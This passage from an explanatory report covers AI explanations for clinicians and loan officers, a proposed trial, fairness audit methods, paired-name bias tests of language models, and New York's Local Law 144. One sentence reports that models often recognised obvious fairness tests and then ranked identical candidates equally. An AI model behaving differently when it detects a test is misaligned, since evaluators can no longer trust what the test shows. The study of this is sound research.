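Clinicians could get more out of explanations than the lay participants in most experiments, because they can compare an explanation with what they know about the disease. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, attributions, counterfactuals and rules all increased clinicians' understanding of and trust in a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate. Ud Din and colleagues report positive results in 25 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured understanding, 24 of the 33 that measured trust and 23 of the 34 that measured decisions. In one study, showing clinicians examples of similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%.

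The count for decisions probably overstates how much explanations help, because some of these studies compared explained AI with no AI. One positive result in the review comes from 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with an explanation as well. Only the last increase tests the explanation, and it was not statistically significant. About 60% of the studies in the review were at high risk of bias, and about 65% involved ten clinicians or fewer.

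Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations keep clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, and only two found that they did. In another, clinicians went along with 86% of the predictions that researchers deliberately made wrong. In a trial in a working emergency department, 45 physicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations but did not change their diagnoses.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that explanations improved performance in 5 of 13 studies, made no difference in 6 and worsened it in 2. In some studies, clinicians trusted the AI less after reading its explanation for incorrect advice, which is what a good explanation should achieve.

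Averages can also hide differences between people. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* reports that explanations did not significantly change clinicians' reliance or trust. But the clinicians who found the explanations helpful became more confident in some estimates and less confident in others, which suggests they used the explanations to judge individual cases.

### The case against explanation research

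Afroogh and colleagues conclude from evidence like this that the field needs replacing. They argue that it rests on five false assumptions:

- Explaining an algorithm is necessary for trust, or at least increases it.
- AI systems reason in much the same way as people.
- People and AI systems form knowledge largely by processing data.
- AI can produce reliable knowledge without continuing checks by experts.
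- Explanations help users trust a system only as much as it deserves.

Afroogh and colleagues cite research in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as real ones. They also cite a study of 457 clinicians whose accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased AI with explanations. The explanations did not prevent this drop, but the figure can't show whether they contributed to it, because it combines their effect with that of the biased predictions.

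A test can stop the endless regress of explanations that they describe in another argument. They start from a point Rudin also makes, that a post hoc explanation cannot match a complex model completely, and conclude that people need a second explanation of how the first relates to the model, then a third, and so on. The lender can instead run the model once to verify that a smaller loan would have lowered an applicant's risk to 19%.

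Others think the field can be repaired. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) proposes a checklist that includes testing whether explanations match the model and trying them with people in the intended setting. It notes that earlier research has met each criterion, though perhaps never all in one paper. *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026) attributes the confusion to missing assumptions about cause and effect, and argues that stating them would make the field coherent. Neither paper replies directly to Afroogh and colleagues.

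Afroogh and colleagues criticise only post hoc explanations meant to win users' trust, and they accept that the same tools help developers find faults. They would instead have experts verify and certify a system's performance. Certification is sensible for deciding whether to use a model, but a refused applicant cannot learn from a certificate which of her debts counted against her. Still, the evidence weighs strongly against using explanations alone as a safeguard, since people who read them often catch fewer of the AI's errors.

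### A trial the lender could run

The lender can test its own explanations by randomly assigning loan officers to three groups. The first sees only the model's recommendation, the second also sees an explanation, and the third sees both and gets outcome feedback after each decision. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of adding explanations, and comparing the second and third shows the effect of adding feedback. The lender would need a fourth group, which gets the recommendation and feedback but no explanation, to learn whether feedback works just as well without explanations.

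Repayment takes months or years to observe, so the trial should start with old applications from people who received loans. The lender already knows who repaid, officers can get feedback immediately, and no applicant is at risk. The data scientist should leave out any applications used in training, because the model would look more accurate on those than it really is.

"Correct" needs a careful definition. About three in four applicants with a 26% risk of default will repay, so a repayment does not prove that the recommendation to refuse was unreasonable. A threshold of 20% makes sense if a default costs four times as much as turning away a good borrower, because the expected losses from lending and refusing are equal at that risk (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). The lender can therefore count each loan that defaulted as four errors and each refusal of a good borrower as one.

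Some applications should contain a planted mistake, such as a weekly income that the software treated as monthly. A careful officer can find the mistake in the file, so accepting the resulting recommendation is clearly overreliance. Planted mistakes also give clearer feedback than the outcome of a single loan, which is partly luck. They let the lender measure overreliance without asking officers to decide before seeing the recommendation, a step that could change how they work.

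| Effect | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Understanding | How often officers correctly predict whether a change to an application would alter the recommendation |
| Trust | A short questionnaire before and after the trial |
| Accuracy | Total errors on old applications, with defaults counted four times |
| Reliance | Share of planted mistakes accepted, and share of sound recommendations rejected |
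| User cost | Minutes per application, and mental effort rated from 1 to 7 |

A reasonable plan is for officers to review ten applications a week for six weeks, with planted mistakes in two of the ten each week. Nobody gets feedback in the last week, to test whether the third group has learned something lasting. Officers will probably be more alert than usual once they notice mistakes, so the trial may underestimate overreliance in their everyday work.

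The lender could then use the best version on live applications for three months. It would see immediately how long officers took and how often they overruled the model, and missed payments would give an early sign of default. A fair comparison of defaults would take at least another year and would cover only people who got a loan. Feedback that late would also be of little use to officers, because delayed and noisy feedback hinders learning, as Berger and colleagues note. Officers could instead keep practising on a few old applications each month.

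The number of officers matters more than the number of weeks. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations requires about 16/d² people per group. Detecting Haag's average effect of 0.09 on accuracy would take almost 2,000 officers per group, which is unrealistic for any lender. Effects on reliance may be larger. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, the dashboard reduced people's tendency to hold firm by about 0.6 standard deviations, which would take about 45 officers per group to detect. A lender with 90 recommended refusals a day will not employ the 135 loan officers needed for three groups of that size, so it would have to run the trial with other lenders. With only four officers per group, it could reliably detect only effects of at least two standard deviations.

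Applicants read explanations for a different reason, so the lender needs a separate test of whether explanations help them. It could show draft refusal letters to volunteers and ask what they would change before applying again. If many name a change that would not alter the model's recommendation, the letter needs rewriting.

### Time, mental effort and skill

In the experiment by He and colleagues, explanations slowed participants down without significantly improving their accuracy. Over ten applications, the dashboard added 12 minutes and the GPT-4 chatbot added 40. If loan officers slowed down by as much, the lender's 22,520 cases would take about 450 extra hours a year with the dashboard and 1,500 with the chatbot, or €13,500 and €45,000 at €30 an hour. Experienced officers would probably be faster, since the participants' times covered the whole session and participants using the chatbots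 had to look at two explanations per case.

Explanations also take mental effort, some more than others. Haag cites an experiment on medical images in which people found explanations of why the AI gave an answer much less tiring than explanations of how the model works or what would change its answer. They also performed better with the "why" explanations. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of 28 clinicians in which more detailed explanations of breast cancer diagnoses were harder to understand and reduced diagnostic agreement. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites research in which explanations helped less experienced staff make sense of ambiguous cases, but added effort and sometimes reinforced what people already believed.

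The trial is fairly cheap. At five minutes per application, 135 officers would spend 675 hours on it, which costs about €20,000. The necessary skills are harder to find than the money. Someone with training in experiments has to assign officers by computer, write down the planned analysis before seeing any results, and keep every officer in the data, including those who performed badly. Someone who knows lending has to plant mistakes that are believable but possible to find. A data scientist who can produce SHAP values may never have run an experiment with people, so the lender may need help from a university or a specialist firm.

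## Carrying out a fairness audit

A fairness audit can show whether the model turns down one group more often than another. An explanation, even an accurate one, cannot show this because it concerns only one applicant. The auditor states the decision and the harm it can do, sorts people into groups, chooses metrics, computes them and tests whether chance could have produced the result. If a gap remains, the auditor looks for its causes, and the lender corrects them and tests again. The worked example covers one quarter, in which 12,500 people applied to the lender.

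### Stating the harm and choosing the groups

A lender's model can harm people by rejecting an applicant who would have repaid, or by approving a loan that the borrower cannot repay. These harms require different metrics. The auditor should write down which harm the audit is about before seeing any results, because an auditor who chooses afterwards can usually find a metric that makes the model look fair.

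Discrimination law names some groups to compare, such as women and men. The lender can add others it has reason to worry about, such as self-employed people. Combinations of groups matter too, because an audit that compared only women with men, and only Black with white applicants, could miss a penalty that falls on one combination. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men.

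### Finding out who belongs to which group

Lenders often cannot ask applicants which demographic groups they belong to. In the United States, lenders collect race and sex for mortgages, but Regulation B generally forbids them to ask for this information for other loans. EU law also restricts the use of sensitive data. Auditors therefore often estimate applicants' group membership.

A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname with her address. Suppose group B makes up 36% of the population and group A the other 64%. Of the people with an applicant's surname, 60% belong to group B, but only 20% of her neighbours do. For each group, the auditor multiplies the surname share by the neighbourhood share and divides by the group's share of the population:

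- Group B: 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.36 = 0.33
- Group A: 0.4 × 0.8 / 0.64 = 0.50

The probability that she belongs to group B is 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.50), or 40%. The method assumes that, within each group, surnames are unrelated to where people live.

Mistakes in these labels usually make gaps look smaller. In the lender's quarter, the model recommended approval for 60% of 8,000 applicants in group A and 46% of 4,500 in group B, so group B's rate was 0.77 of group A's. If the labels were wrong for a random 10% of each group, the measured rates would be 59% and 48%, and the ratio would rise to 0.82, above the most common pass mark of 0.80. To avoid guessing a single group for each person, the auditor can count the applicant above as 0.4 of a person in group B and 0.6 in group A. This method can still misstate the gap, so comparing the estimates with the answers of a few hundred volunteers is worthwhile.

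### Computing the gap and testing for chance

The impact ratio is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by that of the group with the highest rate. New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers publish it for automated hiring tools. The lender's figures for the quarter are:

| | Applicants | Recommended for approval | Rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8,000 | 4,800 | 60% | 1.00 |
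| Group B | 4,500 | 2,070 | 46% | 0.77 |

The pass mark of 0.80 comes from the four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring and promotion. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a ratio below four-fifths is generally evidence of adverse impact. However, a smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. The figure has since spread beyond employment. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) describes it as common practice to treat anything above 0.8 as legally fair.

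The four-fifths rule is losing official support. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how to assess AI hiring tools for adverse impact. According to the law firm NT Lakis, a Justice Department opinion of June 2026 concluded that the guidelines containing the rule conflict with Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) says the guidelines' withdrawal is planned to take effect in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Title VII has not changed. An organisation can still use 0.80 as a rough warning threshold, but meeting it has never guaranteed that a hiring tool is legal.

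The auditor should also test whether chance could explain a ratio. For group B, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.74 to just under 0.80, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. In a third group, the model recommended 20 of 40 applicants for approval. This 50% rate gives a ratio of 0.83, which passes. But 20 out of 40 is consistent with a true rate from about 35% to 65%. Dividing by group A's 60% gives ratios from about 0.58 to 1.09, so the group could be doing much worse than group A or slightly better. The auditor should report the result as inconclusive and combine data from several quarters to get a larger sample.

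In small samples, the usual test for comparing two selection rates is only approximate. DCI Consulting, a firm that advises employers, notes that Fisher's exact test generally gives a more accurate probability. With large samples, even a small gap can be statistically significant. For example, with 8,000 and 4,500 applicants, a gap of two percentage points would be significant although the ratio of the two rates would be 0.97. The auditor therefore has to judge the size of a gap separately from its statistical significance.

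Testing many groups produces false alarms. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons and no real gaps exist, the chance of at least one statistically significant result at the 5% level is 64%. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons.

The auditor should repeat the calculation for the officers' final decisions. If officers overturned 20% of the recommended refusals in group A but only 5% in group B, the approval rates would become 68% and 49%, and the ratio would fall from 0.77 to 0.72. Part of the gap between the groups would come from the model and the rest from the officers' decisions.

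### Why fairness metrics conflict

The impact ratio ignores whether the refusals were right. Other metrics use the outcome. Suppose that 30% of the people the model would refuse in each group would have defaulted, and that the model catches 80% of all defaulters in each group. The results then look both fair and unfair:

| Metric | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of refused applicants who would have defaulted | 30% | 30% |
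| Share of defaulters the model catches | 80% | 80% |
| False refusal rate (share of people who would have repaid whom the model would refuse) | 33% | 47% |

The groups' false refusal rates differ because their default rates differ. In group A, the model would refuse 3,200 people, of whom 960 would have defaulted. If these are 80% of all defaulters, the group has 1,200 defaulters, or 15%. The other 2,240 people refused would have repaid, so the false refusal rate is 33% of the group's 6,800 good borrowers. The same calculation for group B gives a default rate of 20.25% and a false refusal rate of 47%, or 1,701 of about 3,589 good borrowers.

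Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out the identity behind this result. In the lender's terms it is

false refusal rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × c,

where p is the group's default rate, v is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, and c is the share of defaulters caught. For group A, 0.15/0.85 × 0.7/0.3 × 0.8 = 0.33. For group B, 0.2025/0.7975 × 0.7/0.3 × 0.8 = 0.47. If v and c are equal across groups but p is not, the false refusal rates have to differ. The lender could bring group B's rate down to 33% with v still at 30%, but the model would then catch only 56% of the group's defaulters.

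Chouldechova used the identity to explain the dispute over COMPAS, the rearrest tool discussed earlier. ProPublica had also found that, among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equally accurate labels had to have different error rates for the two groups.

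Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated in each group, so that about 26% of the people with a score of 26% default, whichever group they belong to.
- People who will repay get the same average score in both groups.
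- People who will default get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold at the same time only if the groups have equal default rates or the model predicts perfectly. Even coming close to all three requires nearly equal default rates or nearly perfect prediction. The proof applies to any way of assigning scores, including scoring by a committee of human experts.

Later work has looked for ways round these results and for further limits. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) distinguishes a score from the decision based on it. It requires the score to be calibrated and the decision to have equal error rates, which can be compatible in some cases. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the analysis from particular combinations of criteria to any finite checklist, and shows that passing one does not rule out all unfairness.

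The lender therefore has to choose a fairness measure based on how the decision affects people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal rates of missed cases for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal rates of false alarms for a decision to detain someone, and calibration for a score that a doctor interprets. Refusing a loan mainly harms people who would have repaid it, so the false refusal rate is the closest measure of harm in this audit.

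Luo and colleagues note that organisations often choose a fairness metric out of habit or because of a legal requirement. They asked 18 people with no AI training to build their own criteria for a credit model. The participants started from the model's inputs and produced criteria for how the model decides as well as for its results. One criterion measured how often the model recognised good borrowers among foreign workers who had paid late in the past. The group is too small to represent borrowers, but a lender could use similar sessions to find harms that its own staff overlooked.

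### The missing outcomes of refused applicants

The false refusal rates above rest on an assumption, because the lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. If officers followed every recommendation, 5% of borrowers in group A and 9% in group B would default. These default rates alone might suggest that the model is too lenient with group B, whereas the false refusal rates suggest that it is too harsh. Both sets of rates result from applying the same 20% threshold to everyone.

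The lender has several imperfect ways to fill the gap. It can look at applicants whom the model refused but officers approved, though officers presumably picked the most promising. It can ask a credit bureau whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, though many will not have received any. The soundest method is to approve a random sample of people the model would refuse. With 200 such loans, about 60 borrowers would default, and the estimated default rate would still have a margin of error of about six percentage points. Some of those borrowers would be left with debts they could not pay, so the lender should keep the loans small and exclude applicants at very high risk.

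### Testing language models with paired inputs

Paired inputs let an auditor test a model without outcome data. The auditor gives the model pairs of documents that differ only in a name or another sign of group membership, and counts how often the answer changes. Economists have long tested employers this way by sending them matched applications.

Suppose the lender uses a language model to flag worrying statements in applicants' letters. A data scientist runs 500 letters twice, once with a name typical of each group. The model flags 30 letters only under the group B name and 12 only under the group A name. Letters with the same result under both names say nothing about the difference, so McNemar's test uses only the 42 that changed:

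(|30 − 12| − 1)² / (30 + 12) = 6.9.

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so the name probably affects the flags.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran 24,024 such pairs through each of 14 language models, which decided whether to invite a candidate to a phone interview. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. The newer models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes to later stages of training reversed the bias, but GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model in the comparison from before 2024.

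The results for lending were very different. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 8,373 pairs of applications based on real US mortgage applications. One version in each pair placed the applicant in a neighbourhood with many minority residents, and the other in a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap. In New York, it denied 54.7% of applications placed in Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0% of the same applications placed in white ones.

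Llama-3.1-8B was also the model that most favoured Black-sounding names in the hiring test, so a good result on one task does not guarantee a good result on another. The mortgage test was severe, however. The prompt stated the percentage of minority residents outright, real lenders had already denied all the applications, and all four models were small.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared the reasons the models gave. When a model denied both versions, it usually listed more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood one. This was true even of Mistral-7B, whose decisions showed almost no gap. Two applicants with identical finances could therefore receive letters listing different things to fix, and an audit of approval rates alone would not detect this.

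A paired test isolates the effect of an attribute only if the two versions differ in nothing else. In the experiment by Keita and colleagues, five models estimated higher salaries for the male version of a résumé, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But the versions also differed in wording. For example, men were described as "decisive" and women as "empathetic". When both versions used the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the gap.

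*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports the most sceptical results. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. When the test was obvious, the models usually recognised it as a fairness test and ranked identical candidates equally. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference. Under new wording, Black-sounding names appeared to be rated 0.32 points lower, but the two groups of names had been attached to different applications, and the gap almost vanished once Vohra and Ravikiran corrected for this.

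They recommend using several question formats, checking that each group gets the same mix of applications, and planting a known gap to see whether the audit finds it. Their own audit reliably found large planted gaps but not the smallest, so small biases may have gone unnoticed. The lender should not draw conclusions about its letter-reading model from any of these studies, but should run the test on its own letters and prompt.

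### Finding causes and correcting them

A gap in approval rates can come from faulty data, from an input that stands in for group membership, or from real differences in risk. Faulty data is the best place to start because it is the easiest to fix. Suppose the software treated weekly incomes as monthly ones, and more people in group B are paid weekly. Correcting the error turns 250 refusals in group B and 70 in group A into approvals. The approval rates become 52% for group B and 61% for group A, and the impact ratio rises from 0.77 to 0.85 without any change to the model.

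Next, the data scientist can remove one input at a time, retrain the model and see how the gap and the accuracy change. If dropping the postcode narrows the gap and barely affects accuracy, the lender has little reason to keep it. If the gap comes mainly from debt relative to income, the lender should check whether that input predicts default equally well in both groups. A more accurate model is not necessarily fairer. Gao and colleagues cite research on credit markets that found machine learning improved predictions but widened differences between racial groups.

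If a gap remains, the lender can correct it at three points.

**Before training**, the data scientist changes the data, for instance by giving more weight to group B's good borrowers or by transforming the inputs so that they reveal less about group membership. This transformation can also remove useful information. *The Pokémon Theorem* shows that when the groups' default rates differ, removing all information about group membership, both overall and separately among people who repay and people who default, removes all ability to predict default.

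During training, the software adds a penalty for gaps between groups, which narrows the gaps but makes the model somewhat less accurate. The size of the penalty determines how much accuracy is traded for smaller gaps.

**After training**, the lender can leave the model unchanged and use a different threshold for each group. To bring group B's false refusal rate down to 33%, the lender would have to approve about 519 more of the group's good borrowers. If people just above the current threshold have an average default risk of 23%, it would need to approve about 674 people, of whom 155 would default. By the earlier rule that a default costs four times as much as turning away a good borrower, those defaults would cost as much as turning away 620 good borrowers. Subtracting the 519 extra good loans leaves a net cost equal to turning away about 101 good borrowers a quarter.

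Hardt, Price and Srebro used US credit scores to measure how much profit a lender would lose by meeting different fairness criteria in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). A single threshold for all applicants earned 99.3% of the maximum profit. Equalising false refusal rates across groups earned 92.8%, equalising both false refusal and false approval rates earned 80.2%, and equalising approval rates earned 69.8%. The loss depends heavily on the criterion, and it would be smaller for a lender whose applicant groups differ less.

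Keeping the scores calibrated makes correction harder. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) proved that a calibrated model can equalise only one kind of error, and that any method of doing so is no better than randomising some of its predictions. For example, the lender might give randomly chosen applicants their group's average risk instead of their own. In group A the average is 15%, so a randomly chosen applicant with a 60% risk would be recommended for approval. The lender would find this hard to defend to an applicant with a 21% risk whom the model refused.

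Separate thresholds also raise a legal problem. Two applicants with the same 22% risk would get different recommendations because of their group, which US lending law treats as discrimination if the groups are based on a protected trait such as race or sex. Developers often respond by using group membership during training but hiding it from the finished model. The model may then favour anyone with traits common in group B, such as a particular occupation, and do nothing for members of group B who lack those traits. Fixing faulty data and dropping unnecessary inputs carry less legal risk, so the lender should try them first.

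Writing a correction into a language model's prompt may not make its decisions fairer. Agarwal and colleagues told the models to ignore the neighbourhood, or that using it would be illegal discrimination. These instructions did not consistently narrow the gaps and sometimes widened them. Removing the neighbourhood from the prompt would have been more reliable, since the two versions of each application would then have been identical.

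After any correction, the data scientist should repeat the whole audit on applications that were not used to make the correction. The new audit should include the metrics the lender did not try to improve, because the identity guarantees that some of them will change. It should also include the smaller groups, because the correction may have left them worse off. The lender also needs to repeat the measurement while the system is in use, because later changes in the applicants can reopen a gap.

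### The case against group metrics

Some critics reject group metrics because these metrics depend on who applies as well as on how the model treats people. Suppose another 1,000 members of group B apply, all of them wealthy, and all get a loan and repay it. The group's false refusal rate falls from 47% to 37%, although the model treats earlier applicants as before. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues on philosophical grounds against measuring fairness by equal false positive rates, of which equal false refusal rates are a specific case.

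Statisticians call this dependence the problem of infra-marginality. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary people take it into account when judging fairness. The researchers asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer-detection systems. When participants knew of no difference between two racial groups, they preferred a system that was equally accurate for both. When they learned that separate models were more accurate for one group, they tended to rate a system that kept this difference in accuracy as fairer. The paper is inconsistent about whether a shortage of data on one group made the difference more or less acceptable. Many participants came from computing and data science, so loan applicants might judge differently.

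Auditors also learn little from group metrics about how individuals are treated. A lender could equalise approval rates by refusing strong applicants in one group and approving weak ones in the other. Luo and colleagues cite research in which people affected by decisions cared more than experts did about whether similar individuals were treated alike. This is hard to measure because someone has to decide which applicants count as similar.

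These objections are good reasons not to treat equal numbers as proof of fairness, or unequal numbers as proof of discrimination, but they are weaker reasons not to measure differences between groups. The differences in default rates that critics treat as given may result from past discrimination or from records that cover one group badly. Some errors are also visible only when groups are compared. If a weekly income is recorded as a monthly one, an officer reading that single file sees only a poor applicant. A gap between the groups would prompt someone to look for the mistake.

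### Toolkits, skills and user cost

Free software can do most of the calculations in a fairness audit. Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, and AI Fairness 360, from IBM, compute metrics by group and include methods for correcting gaps between groups. Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, began as an audit tool. A data scientist can get a table of error rates from any of them with a few lines of code.

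Choosing and interpreting the metrics is harder. In *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* (2021), Lee and Singh compared six toolkits, including these three, and found several mismatches between what the software offered and what practitioners needed. Deng and colleagues (2022) asked practitioners to think aloud while using fairness toolkits, and found that they needed more help fitting an analysis to its setting and discussing it with colleagues outside their field. Participants in Luo and colleagues' study had a purpose-built interface and a researcher beside them, but their sessions still averaged about 95 minutes.

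The toolkits also leave out much of the audit. They need a column for each person's group and usually one for the true outcome, which the lender lacks for everyone it refused. They cannot detect that the software misread weekly incomes. Tools for discovering harms and for getting organisations to act are scarce. The lender therefore needs a statistician who understands small samples, someone who knows lending well enough to spot a faulty input, and a lawyer who can say which corrections the law allows.

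Questions about ethnicity or health also burden applicants. If all 50,000 applicants a year spent 30 seconds answering them, that would take about 420 hours in total. A greater burden is the worry that the answers will count against them, especially for people who have faced discrimination before. They may skip the questions, leaving the audit without data on the people it most needs to cover. The lender can reduce the worry by making the questions optional, asking them after the decision, and storing the answers where neither the model nor the loan officers can access them. Software can instead estimate applicants' ethnicity from their names and addresses. This spares them the questions, but usually happens without their knowledge and gives them no chance to correct the estimate.

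## Publishing audits, documentation and notices

A lender can complete a fairness audit, find a large gap and correct half of it without any applicant or regulator knowing. Publishing audits lets outsiders check what the organisation did and may also push it to do better. There is little evidence for the second effect, and most of what researchers know about compulsory publication comes from one city's law on hiring software.

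### The documents and their readers

| Document | What it contains | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit summary | Date, auditor, data used, rates and impact ratios by group | Regulators, researchers, journalists, a few applicants |
| Model card | What the model is for and not for, training and test data, accuracy overall and by group, known limits | Deployers, developers, auditors |
| System card | The same for a whole product, including its filters and safety tests | Deployers, researchers, regulators |
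| Notice | That the organisation uses a system, what it does, what data it takes in and what the person can do | The person whom the decision is about |

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in 2019. A card for the lender's default model would record that the model estimates risk on personal loans, that nobody has tested it on business loans, and that its accuracy figures cover only people who got a loan. System cards became common later, when AI companies began releasing them with new language models. The lender can read the provider's system card before it rents a model for its assistant, but the card can't show how often the assistant misstates the lender's own policy.

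The notice has a different reader, who has perhaps half a minute and no interest in version numbers. The lender's could read:

> We use a computer model to help us decide on your application. It estimates the chance that you will not repay, using your income, your debts, your repayment history and the amount you ask for. A loan officer sees the estimate and makes the decision. If we refuse you, we will tell you why, and you can correct your data or ask a different officer to review the decision.

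This would largely meet the notice duties in Colorado and the EU described earlier if it also gave the system's name and a contact address. The 20% threshold belongs in the model card, since it may change and an applicant can do little with it. The list of inputs is more useful, because someone who learns that her debts count can check her credit report before she applies. The third sentence is true only if officers really do make the decisions.

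### What Local Law 144 requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) covers employers and employment agencies that use software to screen job applicants or employees up for promotion in the city. It does not cover lending, so it would affect the lender only if the lender used such a tool to hire staff in New York, such as loan officers.

A covered employer must have had an independent auditor test the tool within the past year. It must publish on its website a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a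 separate violation. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

The compulsory audit is much narrower than the one in the previous section. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The audit does not cover age, disability or error rates, so a summary of this kind would not include the false refusal rate, the lender's most informative figure. This law does not make a tool unlawful because of its audit results, however poor they are.

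The city's rules let an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The rules include a made-up audit as a model for employers, and in its most detailed table only one ratio falls below 0.8. That ratio is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. These women make up about 0.7% of the applicants in that table, so the auditor could have omitted the only low ratio. The exemption has a statistical reason, since selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to about 0.90, but it also means that the smallest groups may never appear in any audit.

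For tools that give scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median, whatever cutoff the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 50 of each score above the median, and the employer interviews the top 20, of whom 15 are men. The published ratio is 1.00, which indicates parity, even though women are a third as likely as men to get an interview.

Candidates can ask for another selection process, but *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the employer doesn't have to provide one unless some other law requires it, for instance for a disabled applicant. Candidates can be sure of avoiding the tool only by not applying. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) therefore overstates the provision by calling it a right to opt out.

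### Searching as an applicant would

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched for these documents in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They covered 391 employers and spent up to 30 minutes on each, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked everything the students had found and wrote to the employers to ask about any documents the search had missed.

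| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a job open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without one at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers email after someone applies, and the true number of notices may be much higher. The sample also leaned towards the professional employers that hire Cornell graduates.

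The documents were hard to find. Students often ran out of time after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages, and one wrote of a company's website, "I could not find it anywhere". Some employers had put the documents in the website's footer, others in a list of careers questions or behind a drop-down menu. Privacy notices, diversity reports and financial audits appeared in the same places, and even trained searchers confused them with the audit reports. Of the records they thought might be audit reports, 31% actually were.

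None of the 13 distinct reports explained enough for a job seeker to decide whether to apply, and the rules do not require employers to say that a lower ratio is worse. Readers also could not compare the tool with human recruiters, because no law requires employers to publish how biased their recruiters are. An applicant who is put off by a tool's ratio of 0.78 might therefore do worse with a human recruiter.

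### Why a missing report proves nothing

Only 18 of the 391 employers published audit reports, but the other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two firms buy the same test. One gives the test score 40% of the weight, the interview 35% and the CV 25%, so it needs an audit. The other gives the test 30% and the interview and CV 35% each, so it does not. Only the firms know these weights, so an applicant who takes the test at both cannot tell which one needs an audit.

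*Null Compliance* lists seven possible reasons for a missing document. Some are innocent: the employer may use no such tool, may use one that falls outside the definition, or may send its notices by email. Others would be breaches, such as using a tool without knowing about the law, using it while still looking for an auditor, or keeping a finished audit private. In the seventh case, the employer has posted the document where nobody can find it, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that it be "clear and conspicuous". Outsiders cannot tell these seven cases apart, a situation the paper calls null compliance. They can therefore count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many break the law.

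The replies from employers fit this account. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two of the other three supplied audits the students had missed. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

The researchers would base the law's scope on what the software does, so it would cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight employers say they give it. This would remove most of the ambiguity. Under the present rule, employers can avoid the audit by relying less on the tool. The change would remove that incentive, which some people may want to keep.

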